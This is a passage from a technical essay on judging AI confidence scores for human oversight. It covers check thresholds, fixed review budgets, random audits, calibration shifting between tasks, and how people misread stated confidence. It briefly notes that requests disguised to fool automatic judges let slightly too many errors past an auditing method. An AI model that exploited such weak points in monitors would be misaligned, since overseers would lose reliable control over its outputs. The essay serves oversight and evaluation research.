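| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

Trusting the score did the most damage, although it went over budget less often than the second method. With a 15% budget, 43% of the prompts GPT-6-Luna allowed on one moderation dataset were harmful. The second method's failures are less serious than their frequency suggests, because a threshold that just meets the budget on past cases will exceed it on new ones about half the time by chance, usually by a little.

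Learn Then Test mostly stayed within the budget, but often by approving nothing. At a 5% budget it found no acceptable threshold for 37 of the 47 pairings, so the software would have had to block or keep everything. The study didn't test budgets as strict as 2%, where the method would need at least 114 accepted past cases with no errors.

### A plausible range of thresholds

An overseer may know only that a missed error is 20 to 100 times as bad as a check. An answer is then worth checking when its probability of error exceeds a threshold between 1% and 5%. She can plot relative economic value over that range of thresholds or average the losses over it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* averages them with a restricted Brier score, which moves every stated probability outside the range to the nearest end and divides the resulting score by the width of the range.

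For the range from 1% to 5%, the result is 0.058 for A and 0.037 for B, so B is better for this overseer, although A has the better ordinary Brier score. A Murphy diagram would show any thresholds within the range where A does better than B, which the average hides.

### A fixed number of checks

If the overseer can make exactly k checks, they cost the same whichever answers she picks. All that matters is how much damage they prevent, which suggests measuring

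share caught = (losses from errors among the k answers checked) / (losses from all errors).

When every error costs the same, this is simply the share of errors among the k least confident answers. For A and B it looks like this:

| Checks | Share caught, A | Share caught, B | Errors left, A | Errors left, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24% | 25% | 1,300 | 1,820 |
| 8,000 | 94% | 99% | 100 | 20 |

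B's confidences direct the checks slightly better at both budgets. But with 2,000 checks, A leaves fewer errors because it made fewer in the first place. A is the better choice for any budget below 7,200 checks, even if a missed error costs 50. So the share of errors caught is useful for comparing ways of ranking the same answers, but the number of errors left, weighted by cost, is better for comparing systems.

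*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compares confidence signals by the share of errors they catch, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model that answered 6,105 questions about company filings. If a reviewer could check 20% of the answers, choosing them at random would catch 20% of the errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true would catch 37%, and a probe of its internal activations would catch 45%. The model got about 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could catch only two-thirds of the errors with that many checks. Agreement among repeated answers would be a poor guide to the unchecked answers, because for each of three models, between 15% and 23% of the answers it gave eight times out of eight were wrong.

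Finding an error is also not the same as fixing it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

(chance of error × chance of a clear fix × severity) / cost of the check.

Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. With 144 checks, ranking by the chance of error alone and ranking by their formula both caught about 40% of the errors, close to the maximum. Their formula selected about 102 errors that the available evidence was enough to correct, compared with 43 for ranking by the chance of error alone, but it left more severe errors unreviewed because those were often harder to fix. They assigned the severities and chances of a fix themselves, and no human reviewers took part, so the gain may be larger or smaller in practice.

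### When is ranking enough?

An overseer who can check a fixed number of answers only needs them ranked correctly by how likely they are to be wrong, provided they all come from one system and all errors are equally harmful. Ranking is also enough if she has plenty of past results from which to choose a cut-off.

The confidence values themselves have to be right if the overseer compares them with C/L, or if answers from several systems share one queue. Suppose she has 2,000 checks for A and B together, and each system has 8,000 answers at 80% confidence. She would pick among them at random and catch about 500 errors. If the confidences were correct, B's answers would be at 70%, so she would spend all 2,000 checks on them and catch about 600.

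Costs that vary between answers have the same effect. The overseer should check an answer with a 2% chance of a 500-point loss before one with a 10% chance of a 20-point loss, because the expected losses are 10 and 2 points. If the system had stated 0.2% for the first answer, the overseer would check them in the wrong order. An error that multiplies every stated risk by the same factor does no harm here, because the order of the expected losses stays the same.

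### Which measures do researchers use?

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* sorts evaluation settings by two questions. The first is whether decisions are independent or linked by a quota, as when a hospital has a fixed number of intensive care beds. The second is whether the evaluator knows the threshold or quota in advance.

| | Separate decisions | Quota |
|---|---|---|
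| Known in advance | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors cost the same | Precision or recall among the top K |
| Uncertain | Brier score or log score | Area under the ROC or precision-recall curve |

The researchers then used Claude 3.5 Haiku to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how they evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 56% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and in 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported the area under the ROC curve and 34% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier or log score for evaluation, and at ICML fewer than 5% did.

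The researchers believe that most real uses involve separate decisions with an uncertain threshold, which is the setting those two scores are meant for. If so, most papers use the wrong measure. The survey gives good evidence about which measures are popular, although humans checked only a handful of the papers. It gives weaker evidence about how people would use the classifiers. In a second model's output, separate decisions were overwhelmingly common, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. ECE wasn't on the survey's list of measures, so its popularity remains unknown.

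### Errors nobody checks for

All of these measures require knowing which accepted answers were wrong, but in everyday use the overseer learns that only for answers she checks. If she checks every answer given with 80% confidence, she will find that A is right 80% of the time and B only 70%. She would conclude that A's confidences are the trustworthy ones. But with A, the errors that do her the most harm are among the 2,000 answers she never checks.

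She can solve this by auditing answers at random. If she checks 100 of those 2,000 answers, she will find about five errors in A and one in B. A rule that raises an alarm at three or more errors would correctly flag A about 88% of the time and wrongly flag B about 8% of the time. The audit costs 100. With A, finding five errors saves 250, which immediately covers that cost. With B, the audit costs about 50 more than it saves, but that small loss is worth accepting to know that the confidences are sound.

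*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses such spot checks to adjust a confidence threshold continuously. The overseer decides what share of all errors may escape, then checks every answer below the threshold and a random share of the rest. Suppose she spot-checks 5% of the answers above the threshold and will let 10% of errors escape. Each error she finds below the threshold lowers it slightly. Each error she finds in a spot check raises it by 170 times as much, mainly because one error found in a 5% sample represents about 20. The threshold settles where about 10% of errors escape.

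This guarantee holds even if the confidences are badly calibrated or the system changes over time, though better confidences reduce the number of checks. The proven margin is inversely proportional to the number of errors, so the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that limits escaped errors as a share of all answers, which is also closer to what matters to an overseer. Both versions assume that checks are always right and all cost the same.

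In one test, GPT-5.4 judged whether models had complied with harmful requests, and the method selected which judgements needed a human label. Error rates stayed close to the target on a set of 7,040 responses. On a set of 1,361 that included requests disguised to fool automatic judges, two of the three versions of the method let slightly too many errors through.

Random audits have also worked in medicine. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) used them to check AI labels of cell types in tissue images, where the labelling process drifted over time. Up to 70% of cells needed no expert review, and errors stayed close to the target for each cell type. However, the guarantee covers the stream of cells as a whole, not the automatically accepted labels on their own.

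### Calibration on one task, failure on another

Audits matter most when the questions change. Messoudi and Mansar's results for Jev, whose developer advertises calibrated probabilities, show how much its confidences can vary between tasks:

| Task | ECE | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (WildGuardMix) | 0.034 | 0.963 |
| Unsafe agent behavior (ATBench) | 0.076 | 0.768 |
| Programming answers (StackOverflow) | 0.099 | 0.790 |
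| Harmful prompts (Aegis) | 0.183 | 0.936 |
| Hidden malicious instructions (S-Labs) | 0.185 | 0.947 |
| Scientific papers (SciDocs) | 0.290 | 0.917 |

On the scientific papers, Jev ranked cases well, but its probabilities were far off. An overseer with a fixed number of checks could have used the ranking, but one who relied on the probabilities would have made many wrong decisions. On the agent data, the probabilities were fairly accurate on average, but the ranking was much worse. Jev's calibration error differed greatly even between two datasets of harmful prompts, so testing on a similar task can't safely replace testing on the task itself.

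Ranking can also deteriorate. Wang trained probes on one set of financial questions and tested them on another. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.07 to 0.16, enough to remove the probes' advantage over signals that are easier to obtain. An overseer who moves a probe to new documents will probably need new labelled answers.

### People don't read confidences the way software does

Software can apply a 98% cut-off exactly, but people also respond to how an answer sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a GPT-4o model and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came with explanations but no numerical confidence.

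People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. A second experiment used explanations of three lengths, with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

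The models are now old. They were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. Overestimation would probably be smaller for a system that is nearly always right. The effect of length is more worrying for today's systems because it is unrelated to accuracy.

More recent experiments suggest that confidence information changes what people accept more reliably than it improves their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people made decisions with AI advice and rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. The AI's certainty had a moderate effect on their confidence (a partial eta squared of 0.12, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation it accounts for), and the correctness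 of the advice had a smaller one (0.03). The type of explanation made no detectable difference.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying uncertainty in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them detect errors. Marking it for relations between pieces of information made them click fewer links and search the web less. An overseer who gives human checkers more detailed confidence information could therefore get fewer real checks.

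Good confidences may still not improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people sensibly accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but made no better decisions overall. The people and the AI found the same cases difficult, so the people couldn't correct the AI when it was unsure. The same review reports that hedged wording lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. When people do the checking, the best test is to count the errors they miss with the wording and display they will use in practice.

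### What if nobody knows the costs?

When an overseer decides to stop checking, she implicitly limits how much a missed error can cost, even if she accepts the common objection to cost-based measures that nobody can say what an error costs. If she stops after 2,000 checks on A's answers, she leaves answers unchecked that have a 20% chance of being wrong. Stopping there makes sense only if a missed error costs no more than five checks. If she thinks it costs as much as 50 checks, each further check would save the equivalent of 10 checks on average, and she has a good argument for a larger budget.

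Experts sometimes disagree about the costs of errors. Guidelines for preventing breast cancer recommend the drug tamoxifen above a certain risk, which different authorities have set at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* compared four prediction models over that range. The one built around a 2% threshold had the worst Brier score overall, 0.042 compared with 0.026 for the others. But within the disputed range, its average cost was about 18% lower than theirs, so people could choose it without agreeing on a threshold. Moderate changes to the ends of the range didn't alter the ranking.

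Costs can also differ for every answer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads documents such as invoices. If a field still has a chance r of being wrong after review, review is worthwhile when

confidence < 1 − r − C/L.

Suppose reviewing an invoice field costs 1 and leaves a 0.1% chance of error. If a wrong supplier name costs 10, the overseer should review names below about 90% confidence. If a wrong bank account number costs 500, she should review account numbers below 99.7%. A single cut-off for both would waste reviews on names or let through bad account numbers. If a careless reviewer leaves 1% of fields wrong, the cut-off for account numbers falls to 98.8%, because review would make the most reliable ones less accurate.

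She can still compare systems by their total losses on past answers, although a short record may contain none of the most expensive errors.

Most overseers will need more than one of the measures below, and random audits belong with nearly all of them.

| Situation | Measure | Data needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known costs, the same for every answer | Expected cost at C/L, with the signed gap among accepted answers | Past answers with known outcomes, including accepted ones | Performance at any other threshold |
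| Costs known only within a range | Value curve, or a score averaged over the range | The same, with the original confidences | An average can hide a change of ranking within the range |
| Fixed number of checks | Share of losses caught among the k least confident answers, and losses left | Outcomes for answers at all confidence levels | Whether k is large enough |
| Different costs for each answer | Total cost on past answers | A loss for each answer as well as its outcome | Rare, very expensive errors |
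| Limit on the error rate among accepted answers | Upper bound on selective risk from a statistical test | Independent past cases like the new ones | Bad answers hidden among many good ones |
| Outcomes known only for checked answers | Error rate in random audits of accepted answers | A random sample of accepted answers | Rare errors and sudden changes |
| People decide what to accept | Errors that get past them | A trial with real users and the real display | Other users, wordings and tasks |
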